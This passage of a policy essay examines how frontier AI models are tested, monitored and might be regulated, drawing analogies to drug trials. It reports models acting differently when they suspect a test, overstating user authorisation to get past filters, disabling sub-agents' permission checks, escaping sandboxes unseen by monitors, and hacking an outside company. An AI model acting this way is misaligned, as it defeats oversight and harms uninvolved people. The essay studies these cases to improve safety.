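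Developers could easily run this comparison. With about 30 runs of each kind, they would detect a gap as wide as Fable 5.2's four times out of five. Detecting a rise from 1 percent to 2 percent with the same reliability would take about 2,300 runs of each kind. The method is unworkable for serious misbehaviour that occurs once in 100,000 tasks.

Suspecting a test can also make a model more dangerous. In the July incident, UK AISI was testing Mythos 5's hacking abilities when the model tried to plant malicious code in software maintained by people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated too.

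A mistaken belief may not explain the whole incident. Mythos 5 also attacked frequently in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model suspected a simulation. This advice is sound because a model that attacks whenever it believes its targets are unreal will sometimes be wrong about that. Good behaviour in a test the model has recognised deserves much less weight.

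### What blinding hides

Medical researchers also study subjects who know they are in a trial. They often use blinding, which keeps patients, and usually their doctors, from knowing who received the treatment and who received a placebo. Patients' hopes should then affect both groups about equally.

The patients still know they are in a trial, because they signed a consent form. They may take their pills more punctually or eat better because a nurse will ask. Researchers can mostly accept this, because they measure the difference between the groups, and an improvement that is equal in both groups doesn't change that difference.

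An AI developer usually wants to know how often a model will misbehave in real use, and a comparison between two groups inside a test cannot measure that. Even a comparison between two models is misleading if they respond to the test differently. In peralice's runs, Fable 5.2 cheated less often than Fable 5.1 by 23 percentage points. Adding the line that told both models about the test doubled this apparent improvement to 46 points.

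Blinding the judges is still useful, because they can't favour a model if they don't know which one produced the transcript. This matters when the judge is itself an AI. Anthropic used both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to judge Mythos Preview's behaviour and found no sign that the model favoured itself, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, another online summary of its system card.

An AI developer would need to hide the test itself from the model. Medical researchers can seldom hide a trial from patients, who have to consent to it. Consent was not an obstacle with Volkswagen's cars, and researchers at West Virginia University found the excess pollution by driving some of them on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

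### Tests built from real usage

The nearest equivalent for a model is a test made from real work. Anthropic moved towards this with Mythos Preview. Its automated audit, in which one AI puts another through difficult situations, had previously been purely simulated. The company added working computer tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. Some tests included copies of Anthropic's internal code and began with sessions from real users, including sessions that had previously led to worrying behaviour.

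Mythos Preview did better than earlier models on almost every safety measure in the audit. It openly identified a test mainly in extreme scenarios, such as one in which it learned that a misaligned AI had stolen it, or in scenarios designed to hint at testing. This suggests that realistic tests give fewer obvious clues. But Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings found that it privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main audit, which mixed realistic and invented situations.

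Recorded sessions have limits too. They contain an older model's words and decisions, which the new model may notice are unlike its own. They reflect the tasks people gave the older model, but people will give a more capable model longer and riskier ones. A company that reuses its customers' sessions also has to protect their privacy.

A harder problem is that developers have to fake part of a test when the real thing would be dangerous. A developer can let a model damage a copy of some code, but it can't let the model attack a working hospital. This makes tests least realistic for dangerous abilities, where realism matters most. For example, Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards to see how well it could run an influence campaign. The score fell in the range that the company associates with harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because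 the targets were simulated. Real people might be much harder or much easier to persuade than simulated ones.

Internal use poses a similar problem, because a developer wants to know whether a model is trustworthy before letting it work inside the company. UK AISI simulated safety research at an AI company to check whether early versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage the work they were helping with. A good simulation can copy the job's files, tools and instructions. But it may still differ from the real job in the one respect that matters, as the monkeys given TGN1412 differed from humans. Here, that difference could be that the model does not believe the work is real.

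### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also try to make a model less likely to recognise a test by intervening on the model directly, instead of making the test more convincing. Anthropic identified internal patterns in Mythos Preview that represented being in a test and suppressed them while the model worked, and the model behaved slightly worse. When the company did the same with Opus 4.7 shortly afterwards, deception rose by more than it had in earlier models.

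This is better evidence about cause than a count of suspicious transcripts, because the task stays the same and only the model's internal state changes. The results partly support both sides. The effect was small in Mythos Preview, which suggests that most of its good behaviour did not depend on recognising the test. The effect was larger in Opus 4.7, which suggests that some of its good behaviour did.

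The method is still crude. The patterns that represent a test may also represent caution or the presence of an audience, so suppressing them could make a model careless for reasons unrelated to tests. Researchers can partly check this by suppressing unrelated patterns by the same amount and comparing the results. They can't easily rule out that the model also represents the test in a pattern they haven't found. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

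Outsiders also depend on the developer for most of this work, since reading a model's internal patterns requires access to its weights. They cannot directly compare the published figures either, because the 29 percent for Mythos Preview is the share of transcripts in which the model considered that it might be in a test, while the 43 percent for Mythos 5.2 is the share in which recognising a test affected a choice.

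### Monitoring real use

Developers can avoid the question of whether a test is realistic by observing models at work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that Mythos Preview is a strong reason to rely less on pre-release tests and more on staged deployment and live monitoring. A model that behaves well only under observation will also behave well in practice if monitoring covers everything it does and it believes that somebody is watching and that the monitors work.

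By monitoring Mythos 5.1 during internal use, Anthropic found behaviour that a test could easily have missed. The model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. At a rate of 0.01 percent, a test of 3,000 outputs would have about a one-in-four chance of including at least one.

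The figure includes only what the monitors detected. UK AISI tested this weakness by telling models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, gives the results for the weakest sandbox. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of runs. When it tried to escape, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. It therefore escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs.

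Those conditions were unusually favourable to the model. UK AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards off and explicitly told it to escape, so the result is weak evidence of how often Mythos 5.2 would try this unprompted. The monitor also caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. Even so, the result shows that an absence of alarms is less reassuring than it was a few models ago.

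Reading a model's reasoning as well as its actions should help, but models can increasingly solve problems without writing much reasoning down. UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps. The previous best was about six minutes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was watching, so monitoring can reduce the evidence it depends on. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

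Old records are another source of evidence. Anthropic found four cases in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access but was mistakenly connected to the real internet. Anthropic then searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. People could not have checked nearly as many transcripts by hand, but the review relied on one copy of Claude to recognise another's misconduct.

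Monitoring also cannot prevent the first harm unless it can block an action before the model completes it. It works best alongside tests, during a stage when the model has few users and narrow permissions. A developer could recreate ordinary tasks from that stage as tests and compare the two rates of misbehaviour. If the model exceeded its instructions in one real task in 200 but only one test in 2,000, the developer would know that this misbehaviour was about ten times as common in real use as in its tests. The comparison only works for behaviour common enough to count.

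## Anthropic's 14-day wait and the risks of a model before release

An experimental heart implanted in a calf could harm almost nobody but the calf. If the pump failed, the calf died, and the engineers took the device apart to find out why. A frontier model can harm people who never enrolled in a trial, even before it has any customers. This can happen while its developer is still training or testing it, or when staff first use it for real work.

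One danger is theft, since a developer cannot switch off stolen copies of a model. The model may also take unsafe actions on the company's own systems, or use those systems to reach other people's. Finally, unlike an artificial heart, the model may help to design its successor. It may speed up AI research so much that a more capable model arrives before anyone understands the current one.

### A test that reached another company

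In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced so the tests would show their full ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to target it.

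The research model mainly responsible for the incident was one OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

The volunteers who took TGN1412 had signed a consent form, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any test. OpenAI had a good reason to reduce the safeguards, but doing so made one of the most informative tests also one of the most dangerous. Artificial heart engineers did not face this trade-off in bench tests, where they could run a pump until it broke without endangering anyone.

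A smaller incident followed on 20 September, when an agent working on a training task found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two more barriers.

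Most of the delay came after the alarm. OpenAI now has a central switch that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this helps little if staff take two hours to decide whether to use it. An automatic stop addresses that problem better. According to 日本時事新聞, the current system halts a job without waiting for a decision if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

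### OpenAI's sequence of safeguards

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company protects against a model's risks at each stage. A safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Examples of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems with no internet connection | Isolation and monitoring | Teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out |
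| Internal use | The internet, staff messages, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, filters and monitoring | Tests for evading restrictions, and replays of past coding sessions |
| Outside release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, filters and later investigation of misuse | Automated attacks, outside testing of the most capable models, and a review of alarms from internal use |

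OpenAI isolates models during research because it does not think alignment can yet prevent harm by itself. A model at this stage has not finished its safety training, and it takes huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. Researchers may also run it at a larger scale than customers would. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents it ran together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

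Exposure grows less steadily in this sequence than it did in the heart trials. A model in internal use has far fewer users than a public one, but it can reach its developer's source code and infrastructure, which few models used by customers can. OpenAI calls the move out of isolation a major change in risk. But outsiders learn much less about this step than about a public release.

OpenAI has also proposed a check earlier in the sequence. Its September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument about the risk, based on evidence. OpenAI regards safety cases as a distant goal, because new and complex behaviour emerges at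 each level of ability.

OpenAI had already slowed down once for similar reasons. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, cites the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

### What Anthropic announced in November

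On 30 November, Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's own measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers need to slow down enough to steer safely.

| Measure | Length | What Anthropic says will end it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in pretraining the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Satisfactory progress on safety and security |
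| Pause in general release of new frontier models | Open-ended | Better filters against misuse |
| Wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days | The end of the 14 days |

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first phase of training, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models. Waiting makes sense as a precaution against theft, because nobody can steal a model before it exists. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company used the time to move more people into security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

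Outsiders can't easily tell how much the company gave up by waiting. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), which quotes the announcement, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to refining them, as it would have done anyway. Staff moves are some evidence against this. Parekh's *Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already left the main capabilities teams for safety and security work, and that over 100 more were following.

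The pause in general release concerns misuse by customers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Such a pause does not by itself reduce the risk from a model's behaviour inside the company, and it may increase that risk if staff keep using the model for months while the public waits. Anthropic did temporarily restrict internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

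### What the 14 days are for

The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. Amodei distinguishes everyday help, such as writing code to filter training data, from models building their successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks the latter may soon be possible and that it would be dangerous for any company to attempt it.

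AI already seems to be speeding up the work a good deal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's research from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the argument on trust.

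Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a "first small step towards a speed limit". He describes no test that the model has to pass during the 14 days and no result that would lengthen them, saying only that Anthropic may increase the number of days over time. As described, the wait alone would not stop a model that behaved badly on day 13 from beginning capabilities research on day 15, although Anthropic would presumably intervene.

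Anthropic could make the end of the 14-day wait depend on the model's behaviour without scheduling any extra time. The new model may still do safety and security work during the wait, so the company could monitor that work and set a limit on bad behaviour in advance. By the rule of three, 30,000 sessions, or about 2,100 a day, in which the model never exceeded its permissions would put the true rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If the model did get around a control, the 14 days could restart after the repair. This evidence would be imperfect, since a model might behave differently in capabilities research, but it would be more than a fixed wait provides.

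The exemption for safety and security work also limits what the wait can prevent. Anthropic's own models found many of its 18,000 security issues, and a model that looks for holes in a company's defences is unusually well placed to exploit them. The wait does not reduce this risk or the risk of theft.

The rule's boundaries are also hard to draw. A tool that a model writes to speed up safety experiments may speed up other experiments just as well. The 14 days start when training ends, but developers test and refine models in overlapping stages, so they have some choice about the date. The rule covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", which might leave out a series of small updates that together make a large advance.

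### Fourteen days or ninety

Amodei thinks the law should require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, that a government agency could extend. He argues against Anthropic adopting such a wait alone. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days with every model might lose its lead and, with it, some of its influence over how others behave.

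In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds this unacceptable. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. He assumes, generously in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the loss of control. Six 14-day waits would then delay that loss by 84 days.

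Even that figure is probably too high, because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait, when researchers actually carry on with the previous model. Suppose that model lets them work twice as fast as they could without AI, and the new one would raise this to 2.2 times. A 14-day wait would then set the company back only about 1.3 days. If the new model would raise it to four times, the same wait would set the company back seven days. A fixed wait therefore slows research most when the new model is a big improvement, which is also when caution matters most.

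The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled the measures in more detail. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results, all of which are highly uncertain.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
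| 60- to 90-day wait, on the same terms | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |

The six-week delay gains so little time because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. When pretraining starts, it can use whatever the researchers have learned in the meantime, which makes up for much of the delay. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, but even double that would be less than a week.

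These figures measure only how much later dangerous abilities arrive. If the six weeks make Anthropic's weights much harder to steal, the delay was worthwhile even if those abilities arrive no later. The 14-day wait may also be useful as practice, as Lifland suggests, because a company that has never kept its best model away from its own researchers does not know how hard that is. The group still considers all of this far too little. It believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

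### Tests that outlast the model

AI models are improving so quickly that a developer would struggle to test one for as long as engineers test an artificial heart. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, track time horizons for METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

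At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months.

| Delay or test | Length | Growth in time horizons meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait | 14 days | 9% |
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | 6 weeks | 30% |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days | 46 to 77% |
| The calf Tennyson's survival | 268 days | About 5.5-fold |
| The federal bench test for hearts | 2 years | About 100-fold |

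If the trend continued, then 268 days after the release of a model with a 27-hour horizon, its successors could do tasks that take one person about 150 hours, close to a month's work. After two years the figure would be about 2,700 hours, well over a year's work. The trend may not last that long, and a model that can do tasks 100 times as long is not necessarily 100 times as dangerous. But a two-year test would almost certainly outlast the model's usefulness. The company that ran it would have fallen far behind, and would have learned little about the models that had replaced the one it tested.

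This is a decisive objection to copying the two-year test, but a much weaker one to a wait of two or three months, because the model would still be close to the frontier.

Longer tasks also make a fixed wait less informative. Suppose a model works ten times as fast as a person. It can finish a 27-hour task in under three hours, so 14 days is enough time for more than 100 such tasks one after another. A 2,700-hour task would take it more than 11 days, leaving time for only one. Increasing the wait in proportion to time horizons would allow for the same number of tasks, but after two years the wait would be nearly four years long.

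### Many copies at once

A developer can run thousands of copies of a model side by side, which heart engineers could never afford to do with pumps. If the failure rate is constant, running ten thousand copies for a day is as good as watching one copy for more than 27 years. If none of the copies fail, the true rate is probably below three failures per 10,000 days of operation. If the copies also work faster than people, a fault that takes a month's worth of human work to appear might show up in three days.

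Parallel runs are therefore a good substitute for long tests when failures are rare but quick, and a poor one when failures need a long history. A membrane in Tom Christerson's AbioCor wore through after 512 days, but 10,000 AbioCors running for a day each would all have looked sound. Similarly, an AI agent that keeps notes may go wrong only after months of small mistakes have built up in them. Testers can partly make up for this by giving a fresh copy a long set of invented notes, but they have to guess what the notes would contain after months of real work.

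Other failures are slow to appear because they depend on the people around the model. Staff who check every action in the first week may be approving actions without reading them by the tenth week, and attackers need time to learn a model's weaknesses. Running more copies of the model does not speed up either process.

Some harm occurs early but stays hidden. A model might write code with a flaw that nobody notices for half a year, or make a mistake in its successor's training data that shows up only when the successor is finished. Ten thousand parallel runs might contain many such errors and still look clean when the test ends. These errors are especially worrying in capabilities research, where the next model may inherit the damage.

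Copies of a model are also more alike than pumps, which vary slightly in manufacture and sit in different bodies. If a model misbehaves only in a situation the testers have not thought of, every copy will pass, and the number of runs will make the result look more certain than it is.

Running many copies of a model adds to the risk. If each run had a one-in-100,000 chance of breaking out of its isolation, 10,000 runs would have nearly a 10 percent chance of at least one escape. The copies' failures may also be connected. In the July incident, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart left messages for one another through a shared internal service.

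A developer could use many short parallel runs to decide whether a model may begin internal work, then keep a few frozen copies working for months afterwards in a closely watched setting. The long runs would finish too late to protect the model's first users. But if a copy began to fail in its fifth month, the developer would know what to look for in newer models and could restrict them before they had run that long. A clean result would be less useful, because a successor can behave quite differently, as Fable 5.2 did only ten weeks after Fable 5.1.

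## Proposals for FDA-style approval of frontier AI

Anthropic chose its own 14-day wait and could drop it at any time, but a maker of artificial hearts may not sell one without the FDA's approval. Researchers, lawmakers and some AI companies want to give a government agency similar power over frontier models.

Carpenter and Ezell call such a system "approval regulation." The regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step, such as selling it. Many laws include only one of these two parts. Some, for example, require a company to publish test results but give no one the power to block the product.

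Required testing and the regulator's power to veto a product strengthen each other. The regulator can insist on good tests because the company needs its approval, and the company tests more because the regulator's standard is usually higher than its own. A company that will soon need approval for another product also has a reason to be honest about the current one. That incentive should be strong in AI, where leading developers release new models every few months.

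Congress took decades to give the FDA these powers. A 1906 law let officials act against most drugs only once they were on sale. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, recounts how a company in 1937 checked a liquid medicine's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The medicine contained an antifreeze chemical and killed more than 100 people. Congress required evidence of safety the next year, and evidence of effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulators could also learn gradually, but concede that with the worst AI risks, the first disaster might be irreversible.

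### Which conditions hold in 2026

Approval works for drugs and devices partly because those industries meet certain conditions. The table lists the conditions Carpenter and Ezell identify and shows how well each one now holds for frontier AI.

| Condition | Drugs and devices | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | One molecule or device | Weak, because developers keep changing models and their tools |
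| An identifiable company | A sponsor applies for approval | Good for the largest developers, poor for people who modify published weights |
| Measurable risks | Doctors know how to look for liver damage | Fair for hacking, poor for loss of control |
| Observable testing | Hospitals and ethics boards take part | Improving, though developers still hold most of the evidence |
| Observable development | Hard to sell a new drug secretly | Good for huge training runs, poor for internal use |
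| A suitable industry | A manageable number of companies, with doctors and insurers as a second check | Few leading companies, but no such second check |

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argued that FDA-style approval fits frontier AI poorly in four areas. One is that the product is hard to define when customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools. A framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 partly addresses this by requiring a developer to publish a new system card if a model is materially more capable than its predecessors, or has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. People will disagree about what "materially" means, but a regulator could define it using test scores, so this problem looks manageable.

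Uncertainty about the harms is more serious. Regulators may be able to list possible disasters but not estimate how likely each one is, and there may be disasters no one has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the period before the 2008 crisis, when regulators' stress tests of financial institutions did not include a large enough fall in house prices. AI testers have since become better at measuring hacking ability, because they can see whether an attack works. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the severe-risk tests and outside audits in OpenAI's proposed federal rules rely on methods that do not yet exist.

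AI risks can also spread. A drug that fails its trials does little harm on the shelf, but a thief can copy and use a rejected model. Approval in one country gives limited protection if a developer elsewhere, such as Moonshot, can publish similar weights three months later. However, countries need not compete to have the weakest rules. European drug regulators were once laxer than the FDA but moved towards its standards.

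Finally, several companies may share responsibility for one AI system. The developer can test the weights but may not know how a hospital will use them, and the hospital cannot inspect the weights itself. Regulators could require the developer to give the hospital its test results, so this problem seems easier to fix than the lack of good measurements.

### Approval before training or at the point of use

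Under the *Certified Safe* scheme, a developer would need permission before training any model using more than a set amount of computing power. The developer would have to describe the planned training, predict the model's abilities and show how it would protect the weights. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would propose an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" stating where the developer could offer the model and what monitoring had to continue.

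A great advantage of this scheme is that it starts early. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that tests before release suit products that mainly endanger their buyers. Such tests would not have helped Hugging Face in July. The scheme also sets the requirements before anyone has seen the final results, which makes it harder to lower the pass mark for a disappointing model.

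*Certified Safe* takes its method from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs and has an excellent record overall. The method's weakness is that somebody has to write a complete list of requirements. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed and killed 346 people after new software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The FAA had approved the plane as a version of an older design and left much of the checking to Boeing. An AI regulator that relied on developers to say which updates were minor could make the same mistake.

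The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) would start with particular uses of AI. It argues that FDA's methods fit these better than general-purpose models, because nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance. A regulator can ask whether an AI acne prescriber chooses the right cream, as Utah does. It can also ask whether the product helps anyone, a question that AI policy often neglects. AI Now values FDA's demand for evidence in itself, because companies had to learn how their drugs worked to sell them.

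These are good reasons to approve medical and other specialised products separately. The underlying model still needs to be examined, because criminals who use it for cyberattacks won't seek approval for that use.

### Outside testers with the power to block a release

In June 2026, Amodei called for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He explains that Anthropic had earlier supported only transparency laws because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and a law written too soon might have required pointless tests and missed the real dangers. He thinks Mythos Preview's hacking ability has removed that reason to wait. He wants qualified outsiders to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

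Anthropic's framework would apply to companies that train models using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These thresholds would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers the suspicion that Anthropic wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford. The framework also includes ways to stop developers from picking lenient evaluators, such as having an agency rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random.

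Anthropic's proposed options for blocking a model are more restrained than FDA approval. Under one option, an agency could act only by going to court over specified violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. A model could therefore go on sale without prior approval, unlike an artificial heart. These restrictions on the agency limit political favouritism, but an ordinary lawsuit could last longer than a model stays at the frontier, so Anthropic suggests temporary orders when a catastrophe is imminent.

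Outside testing also costs money. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models, has a budget of $15 million. The FDA's budget was $7.2 billion in 2024, about 480 times as much. Sexton proposes at least $100 million a year for CAISI. Private auditors could do some of the work, but they may be lenient with the developers who pay them.

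### Vetting without published standards

The United States already had a form of approval by the summer of 2026. The Center for American Progress cites an 8 July Axios report that the Trump administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6, although there was still no published standard.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that this arrangement is worse than a formal licensing system. It also objects to FDA-style approval, fearing that companies would capture the regulator and that officials would punish firms they disliked. But the FDA at least works under a law passed by Congress and has to give technical reasons that a company can challenge. Anthropic had to negotiate privately over Fable 5, with no clear way to appeal. Sexton, who supports mandatory vetting, makes much the same complaint.

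Cato is right about the process, but its argument counts more against secret vetting than against vetting in general. Officials might still need to keep some details secret, such as the exact test questions, because developers could train models to answer them. They could still publish the risks covered, the pass mark and the reasons for each decision.

By December 2026 Congress had three serious bills to consider. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them.

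| Bill | Who would test | Power to block |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, before internal or outside use | Commerce secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

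The MONITOR Act fits Carpenter and Ezell's definition most clearly. The SAFE AI Act nearly fits it and covers more, including limits on how fast a company's models may improve. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If METR's 3.6-month doubling time held, models' time horizons would grow 32-fold in that period.

The bills may not pass. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, offers a milder federal plan that would hold each developer's own safety rules to minimum standards and have independent bodies check compliance. Some companies want more than that, including OpenAI, which wants Congress to require evaluation gates before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before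 it adjourns*).

### Trial phases and public registries

Several health researchers have borrowed the phases of a clinical trial more directly. Clinical Leader (2026) describes a scheme in which a hospital's AI tool first runs where it cannot influence decisions about patients. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends testing the underlying model first and then the product built on it, ending with "silent shadow trials", pilots and a staged rollout. In a shadow trial, the system runs on real cases, but nobody acts on its advice.

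Shadow trials provide realistic evidence at little risk. They work well for a program that reads scans, but less well for an agent, because each of an agent's steps depends on the result of the one before. For example, if the agent is never allowed to delete a file, evaluators can't observe what it would do after discovering that it had deleted the wrong one.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes phasing in regulation itself. Companies would first share their own safety tests. Independent bodies would later run the tests, and regulators could eventually decide whether to allow a release. This would give evaluators time to improve their methods before regulators relied on them to block a release.

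Other researchers want public records of AI systems. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes national databases where developers would report frontier models before release. Hill, in *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI*, suggests an AI version of ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register of medical trials. Companies would register new products and major updates, and assess their psychological, ethical and social effects through small pilots, simulations and longer studies.

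A register of trials would be more useful than a list of models if developers had to enter each test and its pass mark before running it. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 tasks. Any one version has a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure, but there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of the 20 will. If the developer publishes only the failure-free result, the model looks safer than it is. A register would show the other 19 attempts, if someone enforced it. Carpenter and Ezell note that even in medicine, companies leave many trials unreported.

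### A protocol for one model

Suppose a developer has trained a general-purpose model that answers questions, writes software and works as an agent. A regulator might ask for a trial protocol whose main endpoint, or measured outcome, is a serious overstep. This is an action that the model had no permission to take and that could badly hurt someone or cause major damage. An overstep counts even if a safeguard blocks it.

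| Stage | Exposure | Endpoint | Minimum | Stopping rule | Changes that restart it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolated tests | No internet, customers or real data | Serious oversteps, and how long skilled attackers need to get dangerous help | 3,000 varied tasks and 14 days | Any escape from isolation stops every run | New weights or a larger computing budget |
| 2. Internal use | 100 staff, who approve risky actions | Serious oversteps in real work | 30,000 sessions and 30 days | Any overstep that gets past a safeguard returns the model to stage 1 | As above, or new general instructions or longer tasks |
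| 3. Limited release | 1,000 customers, half of them chosen by lottery | Serious oversteps, successful attacks by hired testers, and usefulness compared with the previous model | 300,000 sessions and 30 days | Any serious harm or broad jailbreak ends access within an hour | As above, or weaker safeguards |
| 4. General release | 1 percent of users, then 10 percent, then everyone | Serious oversteps, and harm reported by anyone, including people who don't use the model | 3 million sessions and 14 days before passing 1 percent | Any serious harm returns users to the previous model | As above, or broader permissions |

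New weights would send the model back to stage 1, while narrower changes would need only the partial retests described earlier. To pass a stage, the model would have to complete the minimum without a serious overstep. The TGN1412 trial suggests that on the first day of stage 2, a single copy should work for one employee, and someone should review what it did before the other 99 begin.

The lottery in stage 3 would bring in ordinary customers as well as trusted ones. Hired testers would use some of the accounts to imitate criminals, because few real customers would attempt serious misuse while the developer was watching. Comparing the new model with the old one would provide the evidence of benefit that AI Now wants.

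The first three stages would take at least 74 days, which is within the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for a legally required wait before capabilities research. If METR's trend held, time horizons would grow by about 60 percent over those 74 days.

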